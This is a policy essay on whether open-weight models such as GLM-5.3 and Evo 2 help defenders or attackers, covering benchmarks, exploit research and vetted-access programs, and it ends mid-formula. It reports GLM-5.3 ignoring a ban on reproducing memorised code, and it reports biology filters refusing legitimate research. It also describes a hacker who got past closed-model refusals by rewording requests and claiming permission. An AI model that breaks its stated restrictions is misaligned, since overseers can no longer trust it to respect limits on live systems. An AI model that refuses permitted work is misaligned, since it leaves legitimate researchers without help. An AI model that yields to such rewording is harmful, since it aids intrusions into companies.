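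Cornelißen notes that outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. The delay was a very short head start for defenders. Anthropic had found in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. At that pace, they could just about have fixed a flaw that one of Z.ai's partners reported on the first day, but users would still have had to install the fix.

### The developer's scores and the independent tests

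Z.ai's own figures show a model about as good as Mythos 5 on one test of finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym, the test behind the 0.7-point lead that made headlines, a model must confirm known flaws by triggering errors in the code. Searching an unfamiliar project for new flaws is a different job. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows the difference with a result from the CyberGym paper. When the CyberGym researchers looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, and manual checks confirmed nine new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

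Z.ai's ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the 24% that British and American government evaluators reported in July, which is a small reason to trust Z.ai's other figures. Independent tests of GLM-5.3 also broadly support them. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). In September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. Anthropic found that it came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to reach that class within six to 12 months, and the first open-weight model did so in less than three months.

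Each of Irregular's 13 scenarios requires a model to carry an attack through several dependent stages in a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. That gap fits Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag.

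Irregular also found that the model often drew on its memory of public code to find flaws, which matters more to defenders than to attackers. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This comparison doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original, or for private code the model has never seen. A bank scanning its own software should therefore expect worse results than a test on public code suggests.

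Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the result to reach the right answer. This may not matter to an attacker, but a security team that gives the model access to its network has to worry that the model will ignore a more important restriction, such as an instruction not to touch a hospital's live systems.

### What defenders did with the model

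On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel and software from VMware and Apache. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium-to-high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. SC Media's count may include many medium-severity flaws, so the number of serious ones could be much smaller than Axios suggests. Tsinghua and Nankai universities worked on the tests with Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

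This list is evidence that the model can find flaws, but not that open weights helped. Z.ai and its partners found the flaws before anyone else could download GLM-5.3, and a developer that kept its weights private could have run the same search, as Anthropic did. The news reports also give the number of flaws found but not the number fixed, and the Glasswing ledger shows that the two can differ greatly.

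Z.ai launched two services for defenders along with the model. OpenVuln scans code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, predicted that GLM-5.3 would give companies a cheaper way to do this. Through Open Source Shield, Z.ai audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a model. Both services may help, but Anthropic offers maintainers similar scans with closed models, and a good report is just as useful to a volunteer whether or not the model's weights are public.

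The best-documented fix from outside Z.ai's circle came from research on attacks. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, and some of the attacks relied on an unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on October 27. The researchers paid for hosted copies of the model, so the fix did not depend on self-hosting. Mozilla had also had access to Mythos Preview since April and might have found the flaw with it, but evidently had not by October.

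Otherwise, the public evidence that defenders have benefited from GLM-5.3 is thin. Supporters usually cite Hugging Face's investigation, but it used GLM-5.2. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused, in late August, to analyze a flaw in the maintainer's own project. If the maintainer had hosted GLM-5.3 themselves, no provider could have blocked the request. The case confirms the need for such a model, but Cornelißen does not report that the maintainer tried GLM-5.3, so it is not evidence that the model helped.

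Some of this silence is to be expected, because security teams seldom announce which tools they use, and a team that chose a self-hosted model for confidentiality has even less reason to. A few months is also a short time for a hospital or a ministry to approve a new model. But proponents argued that these weights would help defenders, and people have so far published many more tests of the model than accounts of defensive work done with it.

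### Whether it suits small teams

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed providers controlling them. The US programs have had the most trouble reaching these groups. But GLM-5.3 is as large as its predecessor, and Cornelißen considers the hardware the real barrier. People can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes. A medium one takes up 467 gigabytes and just fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. One such machine could help with an occasional investigation but would be slow for continuous scanning.

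Cornelißen recommends GLM-5.3-Flash to most teams. It has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model, and a more permissive licence. He thinks the full model suits hosting companies and businesses with their own clusters of chips, and that it is the first tool of its class available to them whose terms of use do not block security analysis. Those companies are also the most likely to qualify for vetted access.

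A small team would probably rent GLM-5.3, which is cheap to do. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the model cost an average of $0.68 per task on a general index by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly higher. The closed Grok 4.6 also scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 and cost $0.84, so a team that only wants a low price saves 16 cents a task by choosing the open model over Grok.

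The licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The largest American cloud companies are above that threshold, so a defender who wants to rent the model from one of them may have to wait for a Chinese developer's approval. Smaller hosts are exempt, and nobody needs permission to self-host.

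### What attackers use, and why they might switch

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted criminal in 2026 involves closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarizes a report by OALABS Research, which received a copy of a hacker's working files. The hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa, broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and the models did much of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one rule violation and Opus flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission.

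This is direct evidence against the critics' third premise, that developers monitor attackers or exclude them from closed services. The safeguards hardly slowed this attacker, even though he was careless enough to edit his résumé on the server he attacked from. OALABS identified him from that server. Uren argues that the attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. Uren's claim is a judgment rather than a test result, but if it is correct, open weights add little for this kind of attacker because closed services already give him what he needs.

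Attackers with more to lose have a stronger reason to switch to open models, because a closed service logs what they do. Saxe predicts that criminals will sell private access to near-frontier open models, as they now sell malware and stolen passwords, so buyers would not need their own chips. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers had similar worries when GLM-5.2 was released, which cost about half as much to run as comparable closed models.

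Cornelißen doubts that GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier much, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also afford $20 for access to a commercial model. That is true, but a commercial account also creates a log of its use, which may deter a ransomware gang or an intelligence service more than the price.

Ordinary hosting companies keep logs too. A reader of Saxe's post suggested that attackers had not already moved to DeepSeek's V4 models because the large ones are hard to run privately and hosts may be watching. If so, monitoring by hosts could recover some of the protection that closed developers provide. But when Epoch AI's researchers attacked Firefox, describing the attack as a security exercise and otherwise behaving like real attackers, neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked them.

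Few confirmed attacks bear on these arguments. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. This shows that attackers use freely available agents, but not that the agents ran on open-weight models, since an open-source agent can run on a closed model, as Trail of Bits' Buttercup does.

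The small number of cases is weak evidence that attackers avoid open models. Much of what the public knows about criminal use of AI comes from closed developers, which can read their own logs. If attackers carried out 100 break-ins with closed models and 100 with self-hosted open ones, and investigators identified the model in 30 of the first group and five of the second, the public would hear of six times as many cases with closed models, even though attackers had used both equally often.

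### How a published fix can help attackers first

Attackers who can already manage routine break-ins stand to gain most from GLM-5.3's improved ability to build exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested one use of that ability in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In an open-source project, a fix usually appears in the public code before users can install it, which opens what is called the patch gap. An attacker can often compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack everyone who still has the old version. Until recently, this took expertise and time, or special access to a frontier model.

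For each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the public information available at release. The model had up to 48 hours to turn upcoming fixes into an attack in an offline copy of the browser's environment. It succeeded against all six versions. An attacker could have read and stolen a user's files just by getting the user to visit a malicious page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

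The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including failed experiments and the offline environment. That is a lot for the inexperienced hacker they set out to imitate, but a criminal group could afford it, and whoever builds such a setup can reuse it or sell it. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without producing a successful attack. The most recent Firefox attacks also needed the unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since patched, so repeating them should be harder.

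A simplified calculation shows why speed matters so much here. Suppose that a project ships an update every C days, that each fix becomes public at a random moment in that cycle and goes out with the next update, and that attackers need e days to build an exploit, where e is less than C. The average time for which attackers have a working exploit before the update exists is

(C − e)² / (2C).

If updates ship every four weeks and attackers need two days to build an exploit, they have a working exploit for an average of 12.1 days before the update ships. With weekly updates, which Firefox and Chrome now release, the average falls to 1.8 days, or 3.0 days if attackers need only 12 hours. Users who put off installing the update are exposed for longer.

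Fixing more flaws also gives attackers more clues. Each flaw that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview left a change in public code, and an attacker can use GLM-5.3 to study these changes instead of finding flaws independently. Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them from test versions to users sooner. Closed-source software is only partly protected, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can study finished Windows updates in the same way. The researchers have not tried this with an open-weight model.

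This experiment is the best evidence that GLM-5.3 gave something new to people without legitimate access. How much it gave them is uncertain, because the summary includes no comparable run with GLM-5.2 or with an ordinary account at a closed provider. A browser maker could run the same test on its own pending fixes to decide which to ship first, and the cost of $1,000 per version is small compared with the harm it could prevent. Mozilla could do that with a closed model, but a smaller project without vetted access might need the open one. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open weights favor attackers or defenders overall.

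### Lambert's argument about an open Mythos

In the weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have accelerated existing trends in cyberattacks without causing a sudden break. Others had warned of far worse, and he thought their prediction could now be proved wrong.

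He later collected some of the warnings. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert found more reasonable. In August, after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models this good at security work would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert's forecast is similar, so he and Brockman disagree less about what will happen than about how bad it would be.

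Critics can object that the calm in September is poor evidence that an open release of Mythos in April would have been safe. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Mozilla and Glasswing's other partners had spent almost five months repairing their products. An open release in April would have given attackers Mythos before any of those repairs. If the repairs explain why little happened in September, then the restriction on Mythos worked, and Lambert is wrong to treat the calm as proof that it was unnecessary.

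This objection is convincing for browsers and the products of large companies, where paid engineers used the time to fix flaws. It is much weaker for open-source projects, which by November had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In those projects, attackers with GLM-5.3 could exploit nearly the same flaws as they could have in April if Mythos had been open. If the projects get through the next year without a large increase in attacks, Lambert's view will look considerably better.

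Critics also object that a month was too short to judge. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, victims take time to notice a break-in, and investigators take longer still to explain it. Lambert made his claim shortly before a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in late October, which people called "Black October". They included one in GitLab, a widely used software development platform, and another known as PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain, and on October 29 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

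Lambert answered on October 30 that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies working very hard and public infrastructure failing. The Firefox exploit illustrated his point that several things have to go right for an attacker, including getting victims to visit the malicious page.

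The events of October do not settle the argument. A disclosure means that someone reported a flaw to the people who could fix it, which is what defenders want, and Lambert reads the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. But each disclosure also opens a patch gap. The Binance theft, if confirmed, is the kind of harm the critics predicted, although cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before AI could help with them. Lambert does not link any of these events to a particular model.

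### What the vulnerability counts can show

By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

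That steady percentage counts against the idea that AI would let attackers exploit almost everything. But if the share stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400, and defenders have twice as many urgent repairs to make. The 2026 share may also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in autumn and investigators have had little time to detect the attacks.

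The figures count flaws rather than damage, so a flaw that let one gang into one company counts the same as one that exposed a million people. They omit secret flaws until someone discovers and reports them, and a skilled attacker with a private model would be most careful to keep those hidden. Break-ins that use stolen passwords or badly configured systems need no recorded vulnerability, so the figures can miss them too.

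The totals also don't show how much open and closed models each contributed. Glasswing, OpenAI's programs, Z.ai's partners and independent researchers all added to the count during the same months. The rise in reports began with closed models in spring, so the weights published on August 28 cannot have caused it. Exploited flaws are even harder to attribute, because an attack usually looks the same whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI. OALABS could identify the models behind 14 break-ins only because the hacker had left his files on a server.

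## Biology: whether defensive researchers need open models

Dario Amodei's main worry about open weights in his reply to the July open letter was biology. Defenders in biology include vaccine developers, public-health laboratories and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Like security teams, they need models that keep data private and don't refuse legitimate work. But they respond to threats more slowly than security teams do, an AI developer can check their identity more easily, and a single biological attacker could do far more damage.

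### Why the software cases carry over only in part

Mozilla can write a fix for Firefox and send it to users within days. By contrast, a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of its target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vaccines can come faster, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds them, hopes to cut their development to 100 days in an epidemic. After that, manufacturers would still have to make the vaccine in bulk, and health workers would have to give it to people.

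This weakens the argument for a head start. Seven months, the top of AISI's range for the capability lag in cybersecurity, is long enough for many rounds of software repairs but is only about 4% to 6% of the time it takes to develop a new drug. Software maintainers who learn of a flaw also usually know what to repair, but nobody can prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might create. Delaying an open release by a few months does little to help biological defenders. Critics can also use the slow pace of drug development to argue that developers should never publish a dangerous biological model, because a mistake could not be patched quickly.

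Some defenses work against many pathogens at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions reducing indoor transmission, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and screening DNA orders. Governments can start on all of these before an outbreak, though better ventilation depends more on money and builders than on any AI model.

Vetting is easier in biology than in software, at least for the most sensitive work. A researcher who handles dangerous pathogens usually works for a university, company or government laboratory that has safety rules and can confirm who its employees are, while a volunteer who maintains an important software library may be known only by a nickname. Far fewer people handle dangerous pathogens than write or defend software. But students, doctors and farmers also ask biological questions, and no AI developer could vet them all.

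A filter should be stricter when the potential harm is greater. By the arithmetic from the Hugging Face case, a developer that considers helping one attacker as bad as refusing 999,999 honest users should block any kind of request if more than one in a million of the people sending it are attackers.

Nobody knows h, the harm done by helping an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes from the company's tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. Bengio and colleagues caution that evaluators struggle to turn such results into estimates of risk, and that the tests could overstate or understate the danger. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. A developer that overestimates h by a factor of ten will set its threshold about ten times too low.

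### What researchers gained from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model trained on the DNA of bacteria, plants, animals and people instead of text. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease and write new DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, built it with NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the release included the training data and code as well as the weights. Evo 2 is therefore fully open source, unlike GLM-5.3 and most other open-weight models.

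Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face. It also describes four outside projects:

- Zhu and colleagues used the model to score variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, and the scores reflected how much each variant contributes to a person's risk.
- Jiang and colleagues tested it on the genetics of farm animals, where it could help breeders avoid harmful mutations.
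- Fang and colleagues distilled it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.
- Breslow and colleagues found that it can learn a task from examples in its prompt, an ability that scientists had associated with human language.

The first two projects mainly needed scores, which a hosted service could have returned if the researchers were free to send it their data. The third is a better argument for open weights, because closed developers usually restrict distillation. But none of the four is about defense against pathogens.

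*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (July 2026) describes a defensive use of Evo 2 on metagenomic data, which is DNA from all the organisms in a sample. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Evo 2's open weights gave the researchers access to that activity, which closed services rarely offer. The researchers did not publish their own code and data because of the risk of misuse, but they will share them on request after a review.

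Closed models can also make open biological models more useful. Claude has designed new proteins by running open-source protein-design models, but Anthropic allowed it up to $10,000 of computing per target, more than most protein designers could spend. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude then rewrote more than 30 of these open models to run about four times faster on average, and that the company published the code. A researcher who uses Claude this way needs the open models as well.

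### What leaving out viruses cost

Arc excluded every virus that infects eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. Brian Hie, one of Evo's developers, told The New York Times (2026) that the team "wanted to be extra careful". Hanke, an outside scientist, praised the decision and said that nobody gives developers guidance on such questions.

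Arc found that, as intended, the omission weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses and made the results "effectively random" when testers tried to get dangerous viral proteins out of the model. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does no better than chance on some tasks involving eukaryotic viruses. Bengio and colleagues report that many safeguards of this general kind have had little thorough testing and that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models.

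The researchers whose work is closest to defense lose the most. A team that studies influenza, or a virus that kills cattle or wheat, gets little help from Evo 2 with its central task (in the earlier notation, P(T + m) is barely higher than P(T)). Researchers who work on bacteria lose much less. Arc's scientists used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

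Evo 2 is therefore good evidence that open weights help biology in general. It provides little evidence about whether they help defenders against human viruses, because Arc gave up most of that benefit to make the release safer.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat biological questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to an older model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from researchers. Anthropic defends the filter by saying that helpful and harmful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

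On August 7 Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients and doctors benefit most, because Fable 5 can now help them interpret laboratory results and understand symptoms. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

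The 85% figure is also a relative reduction, not the share of legitimate work wrongly refused. If the old filter diverted 90% of honest biology questions, an 85% cut would mean 13.5% are still diverted. If it diverted 20%, the remaining share would be 3%. Anthropic's announcement does not give the starting rate. OpenAI gives no number either, but acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

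Both companies offer vetted researchers a way around the filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program provides several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. The company developed its access program for these researchers with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists can now apply for Anthropic's strongest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which costs less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The scores are close, so permission to do the work may matter more to a researcher than access to the best model.

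OpenAI runs separate access programs for its main models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized in the life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the main models and lists vaccine, diagnostic and countermeasure development among the approved uses. An applicant must prove its identity, show that the research fits its institution's mission and name someone responsible for managing insider threats. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

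GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to qualified US enterprises, but since September 11, eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply. Under a related program, OpenAI pays for developers of biological defenses to have access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, as one of the first participants, and says that CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are also getting or using the model.

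The critics' first premise, that capable defenders already have access to closed models, is therefore fairly accurate for large biodefense institutions. There is less evidence that this access has improved their defenses. Fourth Eon said it was excited to test the model, and Livermore said the work "may help" its preparedness. These are statements of intent, and neither organization has yet reported a result comparable to Mozilla's 271 repaired flaws.

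### Proposals for managed access

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which biologists to trust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wants developers of biological models to apply more consistent rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, 2026) proposes that they sort tools by risk, define who counts as a legitimate user, and verify users before granting access. Only tools that add to biosecurity risk would need these controls, so a model that predicts crop yields could remain open.

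NTI recommends offering the riskier tools through secure interfaces that let the developer oversee their use. Jaime Yassif of NTI adds that controlling access prevents people from easily removing a model's security features. But university groups build many biological models, and posting weights online is much cheaper for them than checking applicants and running a monitored service for years. Unless someone paid for that service, some useful tools would probably never reach other laboratories.

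CEPI is planning managed access for its own Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a system of AI agents, models and data. The engine would use a federated design, in which each institution keeps its own data, and an AI agent could monitor for signs of misuse. CEPI's choice is informative because it exists to get vaccines made and has no closed frontier model to sell. CEPI has also promised equitable access, though it is still working out how to govern the system.

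### What vetted access leaves unmet

One remaining need for open models is work with private data. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its patients' genomes may be unable to upload them, and prompts to Mythos models are kept for 30 days by default. Anthropic's temporary exception for existing zero-retention customers covers its cybersecurity program and doesn't mention life scientists. Federated systems and customer-controlled storage could solve part of this problem, but until they are widely available, a self-hosted open model is the simplest solution. Most patient data concerns inherited disease, cancer or ordinary care, so an open model like Evo 2 can help without being able to model dangerous viruses.

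Results from a closed service are harder to reproduce, because providers retire old versions. Filters add to the difficulty, because a single project may contain answers from both Fable and its fallback. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback. These records show which model gave each answer, but they don't keep the model available. For sensitive work, a developer could promise to keep dated versions running for vetted laboratories, so that qualified people could check a result without the developer publishing the weights.

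Access in poorer countries is the main weakness of relying on closed models. A small public-health laboratory may have no insider-threat officer and no lawyer to review OpenAI's terms, which generally require customers to cover certain legal costs if someone misuses their access. Even an approved laboratory depends on an American company, and the June order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours. An outbreak may begin in one of these countries, where a delay would do the most harm.

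Open weights would give that laboratory independence, but the released Evo 2 would be little help with a new human virus. A model trained on the omitted viral data could help more, but anyone else could download it too. The laboratory would be better off with a model hosted by CEPI or another international body, approval arranged before an outbreak, and enough local staff and equipment to act on the results.

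## A formal model of whom withholding delays

If a developer withholds an AI model, an intelligence service can still steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or adapt a foreign release. A small public-health laboratory can usually only wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically, on the premise that withholding makes people safer only if it delays harmful users more than it delays defenders. With one small addition, the same equations show how many defenders must have closed access before a release helps sophisticated attackers more than it helps defenders.

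### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use an AI model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers would misuse the model if it were free and easy to get, but would not put much effort into getting it. Defenders, such as water utilities, often lack the sophisticated attackers' options for getting a substitute, like stealing weights.

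A developer that has finished training an AI model then chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access: the AI model stays closed.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get it at once, and everyone can download it later.
- Safeguarded open weights: everyone can download it at once, with its default safeguards in place.
- Minimally restricted open weights: everyone can download it at once, with few safeguards.

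Project Glasswing is closest to controlled access, because Anthropic did not plan to publish the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a short defender-first window.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Commey sets λ_S at 0.95 a year and λ_D at 0.70 as illustrations, since nobody has measured the real rates. At these rates, a defender without a substitute has about a 5.8% chance of finding one in any month and waits 1/0.70 = 1.43 years on average, while a sophisticated attacker waits 1.05 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so the attackers' 0.95 could consist of 0.20 for theft, 0.30 for copying and 0.45 for a foreign release.

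### What a release adds to each group

Suppose 1,000 defenders start without a substitute and each has a 5.8% chance per month of finding one. About 942 are without one after a month, 887 after two months and 486 after a year. If we replace the monthly steps with ever shorter ones and reduce the chance per step in proportion, the share still without a substitute after t years approaches e^(−λt), which is 49.7% for defenders after one year.

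Let q be the usefulness of the AI model to someone who has it (in the arithmetic of filters, q was the share of attackers). Under controlled access, a member of the group has an expected capability of q × (1 − e^(−λt)) by time t. If the developer had released the weights at the start, everyone in the group would have q. The difference is what the release adds:

q − q × (1 − e^(−λt)) = q × e^(−λt).

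A release therefore adds most to the people who were least likely to find a substitute. With Commey's rates, the gains after one year are:

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50.3% | 0.497q |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61.3% | 0.387q |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | q |

If the AI model is equally useful to both sides, defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D. If its usefulness is q_D to defenders and q_S to sophisticated attackers, defenders gain more when

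q_D / q_S > e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t).

Commey gives two examples in which a release adds more to attackers than to defenders. In the first, defenders find substitutes faster (1.5 a year against 0.2), and the release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders over a year. In the second, attackers find substitutes faster (2 a year against 0.5), but the AI model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, so the release adds 0.677 to attackers and 0.607 to defenders.

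### How many defenders need closed access for the critics to be right

In Commey's formula, no defender has the withheld capability at the start. The critics' first premise is that many defenders already have it through a closed service. The calculation below, which is not from Commey's paper, adds that premise.

Let c be the share of defenders who already have closed access that is just as useful. A release adds nothing for them, so the average gain among all defenders is

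(1 − c) × q × e^(−λ_D·t).

With Commey's rates, equal usefulness and a period of one year, the average defender gains more capability from a release than the average sophisticated attacker only if c, the share of defenders with closed models, is below 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. Critics therefore don't have to show that nearly all defenders have closed models, because the attacker gains more even if only a quarter of defenders do.

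The threshold is sensitive to the other inputs. It falls to 12% over six months and rises to 39% over two years, because defenders without closed access have longer to fall behind. Commey also assumes that the AI model is more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which lowers the one-year threshold to about 10%.

Whether c exceeds 22% depends on how one counts defenders. OpenAI's 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were about 1% of a low estimate of the number that need advanced tools. But Glasswing's partners make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, so c is far higher if one weights each defender by the number of people it protects. That weighting makes sense for flaws in widely used software, but less sense for investigating break-ins.

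Access also counts towards c only for the work that the service allows. If 40% of defenders have a closed account but the service refuses half of what they need, c is effectively 20%, just under the threshold. Hugging Face's ordinary accounts, for example, added nothing to c for reading attack logs in July.

Opportunistic attackers gain the full q whatever the value of c, so proponents who show that defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers still have to answer the half of the critics' case that concerns opportunistic ones.

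### Why the larger gain does not decide the policy

The same gain in capability can lead to different amounts of harm or protection, depending on which group has it. To compare policies, one has to multiply each group's gain by the harm or protection the group produces per unit of capability.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that one unit of capability lets defenders prevent $10 million of harm, sophisticated attackers cause $6 million and opportunistic attackers cause $3 million. Over one year, with c at zero and q at one, a release without safeguards lets defenders prevent 0.497 × 10 = $4.97 million of harm. The two groups of attackers cause an extra 0.387 × 6 + 3 = $5.32 million. Releasing the weights therefore causes more harm than it prevents, even though defenders gain more capability than sophisticated attackers.

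Default safeguards can reverse this result. Commey assumes, for illustration, that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%. Prevented harm then falls to $4.32 million, but added harm falls further, to $3.46 million. Safeguards can therefore be worth having even if they are removable. A state agency will strip them out, but many opportunistic attackers may not bother or know how. In this example, safeguards must deter at least a third of opportunistic misuse for the release to break even. It is doubtful that GLM-5.3's do, since the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The advantage of safeguarded release also disappears if a fifth of defenders already have access to closed models.

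Some losses continue after a developer changes its mind about releasing a model, because nobody can recall the weights. Commey subtracts these losses separately and adds benefits that have little to do with attacks, such as privacy, competition and freedom from a single provider.

Faster substitution by attackers makes withholding less valuable, because the attackers do their harm anyway. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds the rate at which open release overtakes controlled access. Let ρ be the discount rate, which gives future harm and benefit less weight than present ones. Suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and let θ be the amount by which release would then be worse than control, as a fraction of all the harm they would do if they had the AI model from the start. The threshold is

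λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

With Commey's ρ of 0.35 a year and an assumed θ of 0.7, the threshold is 0.82 a year. Release is then better if attackers would need less than about 15 months on average to find a substitute. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough that θ is one or more, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers would find a substitute.

### The chance that a head start works

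A defender-first window helps only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish that work and τ the length of the window in years. Commey's formula for the chance of success is

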